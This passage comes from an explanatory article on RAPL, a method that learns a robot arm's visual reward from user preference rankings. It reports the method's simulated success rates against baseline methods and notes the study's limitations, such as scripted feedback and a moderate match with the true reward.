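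In another task, a simulated robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. RAPL reached about 70% success with 150 rankings and 45% with 25. None of the other visual rewards got much beyond 10%. Several of them used the same matching method and the same ten demonstrations as RAPL, but their image networks hadn't been trained on the rankings. The demonstrations therefore weren't enough without an embedding that captured the user's preference.

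RAPL also did much better than a standard reward model trained directly on preferences, even when that model had 300 rankings. This comparison gives RAPL some advantage, because its reward also uses the ten demonstrations.

A program gave all of this feedback by ranking the videos with a known reward formula, so its preferences didn't change from day to day as a person's might. All the tests were run in simulators, and the image network was a small model trained to classify photographs, not a VLM. The learned reward matched the user's true reward only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.59 on the task with two objects.

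The rankings transferred to a different model of robot arm, which would help if a user replaced their robot. But 25 groups of videos would be a lot to rank for every household chore. Developers might reduce that work by training on widely shared preferences first, so that users would only need to teach the robot their personal ones, such as staying away from the espresso machine. The experts who rated robots for Liu and colleagues agreed closely about quality, which suggests that some preferences are widely shared, although the experts all followed the same scoring rules.
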